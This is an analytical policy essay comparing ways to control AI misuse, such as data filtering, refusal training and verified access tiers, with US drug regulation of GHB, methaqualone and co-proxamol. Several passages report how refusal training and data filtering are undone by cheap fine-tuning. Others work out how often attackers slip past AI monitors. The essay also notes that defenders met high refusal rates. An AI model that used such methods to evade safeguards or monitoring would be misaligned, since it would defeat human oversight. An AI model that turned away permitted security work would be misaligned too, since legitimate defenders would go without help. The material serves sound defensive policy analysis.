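# Regulating how AI capabilities reach users rather than the capabilities themselves

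## The points at which misuse can be controlled, in AI and in medicines

Efforts to reduce the harm that people do with artificial intelligence (AI) differ in what they act on. Developers can use capability controls, which limit what a model is able or willing to do for anyone, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests or by not releasing it. They can also use access controls, which keep the capability but limit who may use it and on what conditions. Product and use rules cover how companies build a model into a product, how they sell it and who pays when it causes harm. Governments have faced the same choice with medicines for much longer. The US Congress began regulating the domestic narcotics trade in earnest with the Harrison Narcotics Tax Act of 1914.

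US law treats the sedative gamma-hydroxybutyric acid (GHB) differently depending on whether it is in an approved medicine. In the 1990s young people took GHB at dance clubs and it became notorious as a date-rape drug, according to *Gamma Hydroxybutyric Acid* (2022), a fact sheet from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the agency that enforces US controlled-drug law. By 2000 the DEA had documented 65 deaths and more than 5,700 overdoses and law-enforcement encounters. Congress passed a statute that left the agency no discretion, and the DEA's rule, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2000), put GHB in Schedule I, the strictest of five legal classes. No GHB medicine was on the market yet, but the rule put any GHB product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might approve in Schedule III. Two years later the FDA approved Xyrem (sodium oxybate, the sodium salt of GHB) for people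 with narcolepsy who suddenly lose muscle tone while awake.

Pharmacists and distributors handle Xyrem under Schedule III rules, but someone who sells it illegally faces the criminal penalties of Schedule I.

David Satcher, then Surgeon General, had explained the reasoning in a May 1999 letter, which the DEA printed with its rule. None of the abuse reports behind the Schedule I recommendation involved GHB from an authorised study, and Satcher thought the studies were unlikely to become a source because the drug was so easy to make. In 1999, GHB did not appear to have a problem with diversion, the movement of a controlled product from authorised to unauthorised users. That justified lighter rules for the medicine. It also meant that tight control of the medicine could do little about the GHB in clubs, which came from clandestine laboratories. To limit that supply, Congress relied on criminal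 penalties and on controls over an industrial solvent that illicit makers used.

Schedule III alone would let a patient collect Xyrem from an ordinary pharmacy. The FDA wanted tighter control, and approved the drug in 2002 with a plan under which a single central pharmacy dispensed all of it. The FDA's *Xyrem (sodium oxybate) Information* describes the current arrangement. A prescriber trains for certification, screens and counsels the patient, and enrols them. A certified pharmacy checks that both are enrolled and that the patient has no other active prescription for the drug. It then ships the medicine directly to the patient, one month's supply at first and never more than three months' worth. Retail pharmacies do not stock it. Pharmacies must also report behaviour that gives them reasonable grounds to suspect misuse or diversion. Only the brand still uses a single pharmacy and database,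 because the FDA let the generic version use several certified pharmacies whose databases are checked against one another in real time. The restrictions remain in force. Jazz Pharmaceuticals' *XYWAV IH Brochure* (2026), for a low-sodium version of the drug, tells patients that they must go through the programme to have a prescription filled.

GHB is no longer the only prominent case of a drug split between schedules. In April, the Justice Department (2026) moved marijuana products to Schedule III if they were FDA-approved or covered by a state medical licence. It set a hearing for June on whether to move the rest out of Schedule I. Zimmermann reported in *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries* (2026) that the DEA had started approving sellers under the new order by the end of October. For the state-licensed products, the schedule depends on the licence,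 so identical plants can fall under different schedules.

### From a trained model to a harm

An AI model has its own route from manufacture to misuse, and somebody could place a control at almost any point on it.

The first point at which misuse can be controlled is training. A developer runs enormous amounts of text or images through a program and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. The developer can filter the data beforehand so that the model never learns certain material, as OpenAI did when it removed sexual and violent content from the data for its image generator DALL-E 3. Afterwards the developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, using examples of how to answer them or scores that people or other models give to its answers. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview for policymakers from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4, notes that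 a model trained this way also refuses some harmless requests. Clifford reports that OpenAI cut GPT-4's rule-breaking answers by 82 per cent, but that users found a way past the safeguards within a day of release. These results are for an old model and are weak evidence about current ones, but they illustrate that refusal training changes how often a model complies and may leave the underlying knowledge in place.

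After training, the developer must decide what to do with the model's weights, a file that lets anyone with a copy and the computers to run it use and alter the model. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model, and the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw it. According to Clifford, users of such a model can often switch off its filters by changing a few lines of code, and one study reversed the refusal training of several of Meta's Llama models for under $200. So the controls at this point are the developer's decision not to publish the weights and its security against their theft.

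Releasing part of a model does not seem to be a workable compromise. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users who found a substitute for the missing code online had the whole chatbot, and the rest had a program that did nothing. Shevlane argues more generally that no level of disclosure of "how to" information gives people enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. People can also pass the information on, and nobody can take it back.

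The alternative is hosted access, in which the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud company and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. Shevlane describes this as separating the model as a tool from the model as information, and compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The host can watch how people use the model, shut out those who break the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. It can also run classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests or answers and block those they flag as dangerous. A classifier works as a capability control when it applies to every user, but becomes part of an access control when the host changes its settings to relax it for a verified laboratory.

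A host can also control misuse through users' accounts. It can run a know-your-customer check, verifying a customer's identity and sometimes their purpose before serving them, and it can unlock more abilities for people who meet stricter conditions, as the verified-access programmes of 2025 and 2026 do. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, which would leave everyone with a model that lacks medical knowledge, or it could vet its users and turn away those who want to diagnose patients.

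Most people use AI models through products that companies build around them. The company behind a product can limit the model to one task and decide who may buy the product. Google's image-analysis service offered face recognition only for a fixed set of celebrities and only to approved customers, and OpenAI required outside developers to get approval for applications that used its GPT-3 models. The use of a product can also be controlled, mostly through ordinary law. Fraud is a crime whatever tool is used, and several US cities have banned their police from using facial recognition. Courts, police forces and city councils operate these controls, and the AI company need not be involved.

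The last point of control is the harm itself. Physical harms usually require further steps after the model has answered. A person with a plan for a biological weapon still needs materials, and laboratories that print DNA to order can screen what customers ask for. For digital attacks, people who fix software flaws and banks that stop suspicious payments play a similar role. A fake intimate image requires almost no further steps to cause harm, because the image itself is the injury.

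Control at some of these points depends on control at others. Controls on hosting and accounts, and the developer's own terms for products, work only if the weights stay where the developer put them. Laws on use and defences at the point of harm are no less effective against someone running a stolen or downloaded copy. Later controls also tend to be better at separating legitimate users from malicious ones. Filtering the training data affects the vaccine researcher and the poisoner alike, while an account check can distinguish between them if the host can get reliable information about who they are.

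### The instruments of drug control

US drug control rests on the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which replaced nearly all the earlier federal statutes. It sorts drugs into five schedules according to their medical usefulness and their potential for abuse and dependence. StatPearls (2025), a medical reference work, gives typical members of each:

- Schedule I holds drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin and LSD. Outside federally approved research nobody may legally make, dispense or possess them.
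- Schedule II drugs are as open to abuse but have a medical use. Fentanyl, oxycodone and morphine are here. Patients need a new prescription every time, because pharmacists may not refill an old one.
- Schedules III and IV cover drugs with less potential for abuse, ketamine in III and diazepam in IV, for example. A prescription lasts six months and allows up to five refills.
- Schedule V, with drugs such as pregabalin, has the lightest rules. The Act does not require a prescription, only a medical purpose, though other laws usually add the prescription.

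The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025) describes the closed system of distribution that a drug enters when it is placed in a schedule. Manufacturers, distributors, doctors and pharmacies must all register with the DEA, take an inventory every two years and record each transaction. Distributors need a written order for almost every transfer of a Schedule I or II drug, and registrants must report suspicious orders, such as those of unusual size or frequency. The DEA also sets yearly quotas for Schedule I and II drugs, one for national production and one for each manufacturer, and for certain opioids it must lower them by the amount it estimates will be diverted from legal supply. A prescription is valid only if it is written for a legitimate medical purpose, and the pharmacist who fills it shares responsibility with the doctor who wrote it. Patients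 do not register, and a medicine leaves the closed system, and the DEA's accounting, when it reaches them.

Scheduling can be slow. Plaintiffs in a 2019 court case documented an average wait of about nine years for decisions on petitions to reclassify a drug. In an emergency, the DEA can put a substance in Schedule I for two years after 30 days' notice, and can extend this by a year if permanent proceedings are under way. The Act also treats an unlisted, unapproved substance as Schedule I if it closely resembles a Schedule I or II drug in structure or effect and someone intends people to consume it.

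Three further controls apply to the medicine itself, its distribution and its sale. An abuse-deterrent formulation keeps the same active ingredient but makes the product physically or chemically harder to misuse, typically by making it difficult to crush for snorting or dissolve for injection. The FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Analgesics* states that products on the market do not effectively deter people from simply swallowing the pills, one of the most common forms of abuse, and that some potential for abuse may always remain because the product has to deliver the opioid to the patient. Refusal training has a similar limit, because a model that helps defenders understand an attack has to contain knowledge of how the attack works.

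The restricted programme for Xyrem is a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a set of conditions that the FDA attaches to a medicine with serious risks. The FDA has approved nearly 300 REMS since 2008, many of them much milder than Xyrem's. About 75 were in place in late 2014, according to an FDA perspective for physicians, *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* (2015). Of these, 36 consisted only of letters, websites and fact sheets. The other 39 had "elements to assure safe use", meaning steps such as certification, training or monitoring that clinicians must complete before or while they supply the drug. The difference between these two groups is about as large as the difference between an AI developer that publishes a safety notice and one that verifies each user.

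The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets separate rules for promotion. If a drug's labelling, advertising or promotion is false or misleading in any respect, the drug counts as misbranded and nobody may sell it across state lines. Manufacturers who call a pill abuse-deterrent must support the claim with evidence.

| Drug instrument | Nearest AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Access tiers that reflect how dangerous an ability is | Congress or the DEA schedules a drug by legal process; a developer can set its own tiers |
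| Registration of makers, distributors, doctors and pharmacies | Know-your-customer checks on accounts | The DEA registers everyone except the patient; the AI check falls on the end user |
| Transaction records and suspicious-order reports | Logs of requests and flags from classifiers | The DEA loses sight of a pill at the patient; a host can see every request |
| Refill limits | Usage caps and expiry dates on access | A refill is a fixed dose; one answer may be all a misuser needs |
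| Production quotas | Limits on who may hold the weights | Pills run out; a copied file does not |
| Controls on precursor chemicals | Controls on the chips and software for training | A chemical goes into one batch; the same chips can train many models |
| Abuse-deterrent formulation | Refusal training | A pill keeps its formulation after sale; a host can update a model, and the holder of a copy can undo its training |
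| REMS | Verified access with conditions on use | The FDA imposes a REMS by law; developers have built access programmes of their own accord |
| Rules on promotion | Rules against misleading claims about a model | The FDA approves a drug for named conditions; a general-purpose model has no such list |

Most people who misuse a medicine hurt themselves, whereas the feared misuses of AI mostly hurt someone else, and this difference affects every row. (GHB is a partial exception, since people have used it to drug others.) Regulators can reasonably count a drug control as a success if it lowers overdoses by a fifth. That standard works well enough for fraud or harassment with AI, but not for the case that worries Clifford, in which a single user builds a biological weapon and lowering the average rate of misuse offers little reassurance.

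### The question in dispute

Hardly anyone proposes to rely on one point of control alone. The four main positions differ on where the main burden should fall and what to give up when controls conflict. Supporters of capability control want developers to keep the most dangerous abilities out of released models, on the grounds that every later barrier lets some misuse through. Supporters of access control would keep those abilities and verify the people who ask for them, because defenders and researchers need much the same knowledge as attackers. Another camp would regulate products, sellers and uses, and hold companies liable for harm, since the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Others expect the capabilities to spread whatever developers and governments do, so they would focus on preparing for that by fixing software, screening DNA orders and strengthening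 other defences that can prevent injury after a model has given its answer.

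## The case for controlling the capability itself

One reason to keep dangerous abilities out of AI models, or not to release models that have them, is that a developer cannot recall weights it has published. *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023) gives the example of GPT-4Chan, which its maker built on freely available weights and trained to produce hate speech in the style of an internet forum. The hosting site Hugging Face eventually took it down, but by then people had downloaded it more than 1,500 times and copies were available elsewhere. If a developer learned after publishing a model's weights that the model could help design a biological weapon, it could publish a safer version, but people could keep using the original.

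Harris adds that training a leading model could cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars when he wrote. Of the hundreds or thousands of organised groups that might want to do harm, he thought only a few could manage it, mostly the militaries and intelligence agencies of wealthy states. The rest depend on what others release. If that is right, a handful of companies largely determine what most terrorists and criminals can use, and a regulator needs to watch only those companies.

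Some misuse of AI has to be prevented, because the ways society deals with most crime afterwards would do little to help. Banks refund stolen money and courts jail thieves, but a prison sentence does nothing for the victims of an epidemic, and someone who expects to die in an attack has little reason to fear prison. Governments already reason this way about nuclear weapons. They can't reliably defend against a nuclear attack and don't want to rely on retaliation, so they try to stop others from getting the weapons.

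### Weighing misuse prevented against use lost

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the most careful version of the argument. It describes a "misuse chain" with three stages: someone acquires the capabilities needed for a harmful act, the act reaches its victims, and other people respond by punishing the offender or changing the rules. Society can intervene at each stage. The paper's "capability interventions" cover every intervention at the first stage, including identity checks on users and limits on who can buy chips, so the term includes access controls as well as capability controls. It also includes limits on things other than AI, such as the screening of DNA orders, an example given in the journal version (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025).

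Anderljung and Hazell would generally prefer to act late in the chain, where it is easier to tell a criminal from, say, someone paid to test a network's security. They think restrictions on capabilities are most justified when later measures are inadequate, when the harm is very large, and when the restriction barely touches legitimate use. Nearly every restriction costs some legitimate use, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they express it as the product of two ratios:

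- Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a misuse caught ÷ average effect on a use caught)

The paper describes the Targetedness Ratio in words as use lost divided by harm prevented, but its equation inverts this, and its later discussion treats a high ratio as good. Under the equation's definition, the product is the harm prevented divided by the legitimate value lost. If the product is above 1, the restriction does more good than damage.

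Toxin prediction is Anderljung and Hazell's most alarming case. In 2021 two researchers took a drug-discovery program that normally penalised toxicity and changed it to reward toxicity instead. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers host such programs, block outputs above a certain toxicity, and let researchers working on countermeasures apply for an exemption.

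Suppose chemists send a hosted program a million requests a year worth $50 each, and would-be poisoners send ten, each with an expected harm of $1 million. The total expected harm is $10 million and the total value is $50 million, so the Value Ratio is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2. The filter catches 80 per cent of the malicious requests and 2 per cent of the legitimate ones. Blocking a malicious request removes only 90 per cent of its expected harm, since some poisoners will find another way. Blocking a legitimate request loses only half its value, since the exemption recovers the rest. The Targetedness Ratio is therefore (80 ÷ 2) × (90 ÷ 50), or 72, and the product of the two ratios is 14.4. The table compares this with closing the service to everyone.

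| Control | Expected harm per misuse | Harm prevented | Legitimate value lost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with exemptions | $1 million | $7.2 million | $0.5 million | 14.4 |
| Closing the service | $1 million | $9 million | $50 million | 0.18 |
| Closing the service | $10 million | $90 million | $50 million | 1.8 |
| Closing it when a public substitute cuts the effect on misuse to 10 per cent | $10 million | $10 million | $50 million | 0.2 |

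In the third row, closing the service seems worthwhile only compared with doing nothing. If the host already runs the filter, closing the service would prevent another $18 million of harm but destroy another $49.5 million of value. With these numbers, closure is better than the filter only when the expected harm of each misuse exceeds $27.5 million. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $27.5 billion attack gives that figure, and nobody knows whether the real chance is one in a thousand or one in a million. Much of the disagreement about capability control is probably about this number. The last row matters too, because the two researchers had built their program from public data and software.

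The other two cases give less support to removing abilities. Spear phishing means sending fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient, and a model that can't write them would also struggle to write marketing emails. Anderljung and Hazell propose hosting the model and investigating users who repeatedly produce suspicious text. They also note that detection is not very targeted, since an OpenAI detector caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of other text. For harmful images, they expect word filters to block innocent requests while missing indirect descriptions, and prefer invisible watermarks that help social media platforms recognise fakes. Both proposals leave the model able to produce the harmful content. They would rather some systems did not exist, such as DeepNude, an application for removing the clothes from people in photographs, but DeepNude had negligible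 legitimate uses.

### Keeping knowledge out of the model

Filtering the training data is the purest form of capability control. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their filter searched each document for terms from a list that another model had drawn up from 24,453 biology documents. If it found two or more, a small classifier decided whether to keep the document. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8 per cent of the total. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used in training.

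The researchers then tested the models on harmless biology questions as a proxy for weapons knowledge. On the harder of two formats, in which the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not suffer. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

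O'Brien and colleagues themselves say this is not much in absolute terms, because anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of undoing the safeguard below $100. They assume the attacker already has suitable text. Getting that text may be the harder part, because the biology documents used in the test came from a project that cost over $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection would presumably be harder to assemble.

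That obstacle disappears when the missing data are public. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. The filter hurt larger models' performance on viruses more than smaller models', as its designers would hope, but fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the performance for about $80 at most. Even before fine-tuning, the largest model's predictions of mutation effects had clearly worsened only for retroviruses, and those for the influenza family had hardly changed.

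Other researchers have found stronger methods. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation, whereas filtering whole documents gave a factor of about 30. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained the model against the unwanted text while it was learning everything else. The model then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. These models had fewer than 2 billion weights. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew, but a much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from related science, and experiments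 at this scale can't rule that out.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. An AI agent that can search the web could therefore look up some of what was filtered out, although the user could have searched too.

It is also hard to decide what to remove. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that dangerous and benign knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causes, so removing one can damage the other. Its method instead puts a marker before hazardous sentences in the training text, so that the model knows the material and learns to recognise what it should refuse. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises the political objection that a filter able to remove virology can also remove a historical event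 or a viewpoint.

Developers do filter their training data, but outsiders know little about how well they do it. OpenAI says in its documentation for an open-weight model that it filtered out hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and Anthropic has trained pairs of models to measure the effect of removing weapons information. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

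### Refusals, withheld models and licences

Refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in the model, is cheaper than filtering but much less reliable. Rathi and Radford's review of earlier work concludes that attempts to remove the knowledge afterwards also fail once the model is trained a little more. Safeguards can fail even when nobody is attacking them. O'Brien and colleagues tested one that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, and it quickly stopped working when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text. Businesses routinely fine-tune models on harmless text like this. The safeguard did stop filtered models from using dangerous information in a supplied passage, which is a reason to combine it with filtering, but no combination tested withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

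If neither method is dependable once the weights are public, the remaining option is not to publish them. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell's summary of their paper, recommends hosted access for high-risk systems and suggests that developers might refrain from building some systems at all. The main reason for involving governments is that one developer's restraint achieves little if another releases something similar. Maiwald and colleagues expect open-weight models to offer the leading models' dual-use abilities within months.

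Harris wants a licensing system in which regulators can block a model that fails tests. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the drug regulation that such proposals usually cite. Under "approval regulation", a regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. Because the regulator can refuse approval, companies test more than they otherwise would. They also want to stay on good terms with the agency, since new drugs bring in the most profit and the agency will judge the next one.

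Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for this exist in AI. A drug is a fixed molecule, so results from thousands of patients are evidence about one product, whereas a model changes when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools. It is unclear when a changed model becomes a new product that needs fresh approval. Toxicologists know that drugs often damage the liver and can estimate the rate, but nobody has comparable figures for AI catastrophes. An unapproved drug can be stored safely, but an unapproved model is a target for theft, so approval might have to begin before training. Even the FDA has trouble enforcing its requirements. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study them further.

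Some of these problems may shrink. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could notice an unreported project, and rising costs may keep the number of developers small. Carpenter and Ezell note that US drug regulators began in 1906 with no veto over medicines and took decades to acquire their present powers. They worry that learning from experience in this way could be disastrous with AI if an early failure is catastrophic.

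### Methaqualone and co-proxamol

Methaqualone was a sedative best known in the United States as Quaalude. According to Points, a drug-history blog, the government had put it in Schedule II by the end of 1973 and the DEA was lowering production quotas every year. Thefts from factories and prescriptions from obliging doctors continued to supply an illicit market, and patients could buy a prescription at "stress clinics" for about $100. Smugglers added to the supply. A 1981 operation described by the DEA (2021) targeted 14 trafficking organisations that were bringing in marijuana and millions of doses of methaqualone.

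PBS credits Gene Haislip, a senior DEA official, with cutting off the supply of the powder used to make Quaaludes. The powder came from manufacturers in West Germany, Austria, Hungary and China, and Haislip persuaded the government of every country with such a factory to stop the trade. The DEA had estimated that 20 million pills were on the street in 1980 and that the number would double within a year. By 1984 Quaaludes had almost vanished from the American market.

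This is a striking result for a control on supply, especially after a decade in which controls on prescriptions had only partly worked. But the predicted doubling was the DEA's own estimate, and *Quaaludes* (Stern, 2015) quotes the historian David Herzberg as saying the drug left the market "before truly widespread problems were reported". The pill's disappearance also doesn't show what its users took instead.

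Researchers measured the second case much better. Co-proxamol was a British painkiller that combined paracetamol with an opioid, and a fatal dose was not much larger than an effective one. It accounted for 766 suicides in England and Wales between 1997 and 1999, a fifth of all suicides by drug poisoning. In January 2005 regulators announced that they would withdraw it completely by the end of 2007. Until then, doctors were to start no new patients on it and move existing ones to other painkillers where they could.

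*Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2012) compared deaths after the announcement with the trend before it. Suicides with co-proxamol alone, including deaths where the coroner left the intent open, fell from 189 in 2004 to 52 in 2007 and 8 in 2010. Allowing for the earlier decline, the researchers estimated a 61 per cent reduction, or about 500 fewer suicides over six years. Doctors prescribed more of most other painkillers, yet suicides involving the seven alternatives the researchers tracked did not rise significantly.

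There was no clear fall in total suicides, but this doesn't refute the finding. The estimated reduction was 21 deaths a quarter, and the estimate for all suicides, which ranged from 81 fewer to 104 more, was too imprecise to detect a change of that size. Hawton and colleagues also could not measure whether people switched to methods other than poisoning, though they thought a large shift unlikely because suicidal people often prefer a particular method.

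Ireland withdrew the same painkiller all at once in January 2006. *Use of analgesics in intentional drug overdose presentations to hospital* (Corcoran, Reulbach and colleagues, 2010) found that hospital visits for deliberate overdoses involving it were 84 per cent lower over the next three years. The paper also cites Sweden, which only restricted prescribing of medicines containing the opioid, and where deaths from it fell by 62 per cent. Restricting access may therefore have worked about as well in Sweden as withdrawal did in Britain, although the countries and periods differ.

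### Whether AI meets the same conditions

In both cases officials could cut off most of the supply by dealing with a few manufacturers, and doctors had other medicines to offer. AI only partly meets the first condition. Few companies can train a leading model, but a published model, unlike a supply of pills, can be copied indefinitely, so capability control is most likely to work before a dangerous ability is first released. Haislip also needed only a few governments to agree, and the product was presumably of little importance to them. Carpenter and Ezell expect some states to pursue AI for themselves, and lighter regulation might attract developers from elsewhere.

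Removing the painkiller co-proxamol seems to have saved lives because many people in a crisis did not switch to another painkiller. Someone who misuses AI on impulse might behave similarly, but a group that plans an attack for months has time to look for another model.

A model without detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens is probably a good substitute for most customers, since filtering barely affected performance on other subjects in the experiments, but it is a poor substitute for a vaccine researcher. Britain let patients who could not easily change painkillers keep their prescriptions during the phase-out. A developer could make similar exceptions by keeping two versions of a model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to produce both in one training run, by confining dual-use knowledge to separate modules that the developer can include or leave out.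 In tests on models with up to 5 billion weights, leaving the modules out gave results close to those of data filtering. The developer would still have to decide who gets the full version.

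## The case for controlling access: verified users and tiers

An engineer who wants to repair a flaw in a bank's software and a thief who wants to exploit it both have to find it first. Both may also write a small program that triggers the flaw, the engineer to check that the repair works. An AI developer often can't tell from the wording of a request which of them sent it. Supporters of access control therefore want the developer to check who the user is, whose systems they are working on, and who is accountable for them if something goes wrong.

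Structured access, the theory behind hosted models, provides a framework for controlling access. Shevlane separates use controls, which govern who may do what with a model, from controls that stop users altering the model or building a copy without those limits. Use controls can be procedures as well as software. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 allowed customers to extract keywords from a passage and forbade spam, while staff decided case by case whether to allow applications that wrote social media posts. Training that last rule into the model would have been hard because the right answer depended on the application. A host can also cap each user's queries, which makes it harder to train an imitation on the model's answers.

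Restriction alone can leave defenders worse off. A criminal can steal a restricted model or wait for an open-weight one, while a hospital that follows the rules goes without. Under differential access, a developer therefore gives defenders dangerous capabilities before other people get them, and may help defenders use them. In April 2026, Anthropic let selected companies prepare their defences with its unreleased Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to *Daybreak*, the page for its security products.

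Defenders had been asking for something like this. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many met high refusal rates across the leading models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio gave the example of Hugging Face, a model-hosting site whose staff had been unable to use frontier models while responding to an attack on the company.

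### Catching misusers who get past refusals

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, an essay from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, makes a case for access control that doesn't depend on the model reliably refusing dangerous requests. If a would-be bioterrorist needs hundreds of answers, the host can stop them even if it misses most of their dangerous requests, provided that it catches one, bans the user and makes it hard to open another account.

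In the essay's plan for biology, the developer first limits the capabilities of its main model by removing virology and synthetic biology from the training data. It then trains a second version on the removed material and sells access to it separately. Users of this version submit identification such as a passport and pay perhaps five times the usual price, which discourages casual use and covers the cost of monitoring. Several AI monitors check requests and answers, and biologists read the most suspicious ones. If they find an attempt at bioterrorism, the company bans the user and informs the FBI. It also bans anyone who tries to trick the model, since they could otherwise practise until they succeeded.

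Suppose the company can afford to have people read one request in a thousand, and monitors set to flag that share catch only 5 per cent of a skilled attacker's dangerous requests. An attacker who needs 100 answers has a 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 0.6 per cent, chance of getting them all, so the company catches 99.4 per cent of such attackers before they finish.

The result depends heavily on how many answers someone needs. Someone who needs only ten has a 60 per cent chance of escaping detection, and the monitors would have to catch 40 per cent of dangerous requests, rather than 5, to restore the original odds. The calculation also assumes that each request has an independent chance of being caught, but a disguise that gets past the monitors once will probably do so again. The essay's remedy is to use monitors built on different models and show them different parts of each exchange, so that one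 disguise is less likely to work on all of them.

The number of attackers also matters. With 200, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one gets through. The essay therefore suggests that if the FBI has more than three open investigations into bioweapons attempts that used the model, the company should either close the service or make the monitoring much more reliable. Before launch, the company would also hire teams of biologists and AI specialists to try around 50 varied dangerous requests, and would go ahead only if they were very likely to be caught.

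For cybercrime, the essay accepts a looser standard. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so it assumes that a model does harm mainly by making their labour cheaper. It estimates that keeping damage below $100 million might only require keeping criminal requests below 100,000, which implies about $1,000 of damage per request. That assumption is now out of date. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its newest security model wrote working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for 948 known Linux vulnerabilities. An earlier model had managed 166. A single successful request for such an exploit could be worth far more than $1,000 to a criminal.

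One commenter on the essay raised a similar problem for biology, where a model better than human experts might provide the crucial help in a handful of answers and would also attract governments with the resources to attack its safeguards. The reply was that a person could read every request to a narrow tool, such as one that designs proteins. That might work for a tool with a few hundred specialist users, but not for a general model. The essay also concedes that its scheme does nothing about open-weight models.

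### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program applies many of these ideas to security work. It had a single level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic divided it into three tiers. Each tier relaxes the cyber safeguards on the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models by a different amount. Customers who only want to review code or patch known flaws do not need to join.

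| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised simulated attacks and the tools for them | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
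| Security conditions | Multi-factor sign-in; access keys replaced at least weekly | Also phishing-resistant sign-in, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Also single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

The application resembles registration with the DEA. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and organisations give their legal name, address and business registration number. Red Team applicants must also prove that they do this work. A small testing firm, for example, must be at least a year old, have two testers with recognised certificates, and produce a recent report, contract or client reference. The DEA can rely on doctors' existing medical licences, but penetration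 testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, have no equivalent. Anthropic instead relies on private certificates, membership of professional bodies and public credit for finding flaws.

After approval, the organisation's administrator decides which staff get access. Anthropic therefore depends on the organisation's judgement at this step, much as the DEA registers doctors and lets them choose their patients. For the two higher tiers, the administrator may add only members of the team named in the application.

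Drug registrants must record each transaction, and Anthropic similarly requires nearly everyone in the programme to accept data retention. Organisations already exempt for its Mythos or Fable models can avoid retention for internal work. One drawback of retention is that Anthropic's records can reveal more than a pharmacy's, because the log of a simulated attack may list security weaknesses the customer has not fixed. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

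The seat caps are the closest equivalent to a quota. If an organisation exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it is back within the limit. But a seat cap limits only how many people can use the model, while the DEA's quotas limit how much of a drug a manufacturer can make. One approved tester could still run AI agents all day. Replacing access keys every week works like the expiry date on a prescription, because a stolen key soon becomes useless. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will no longer accept long-lived keys.

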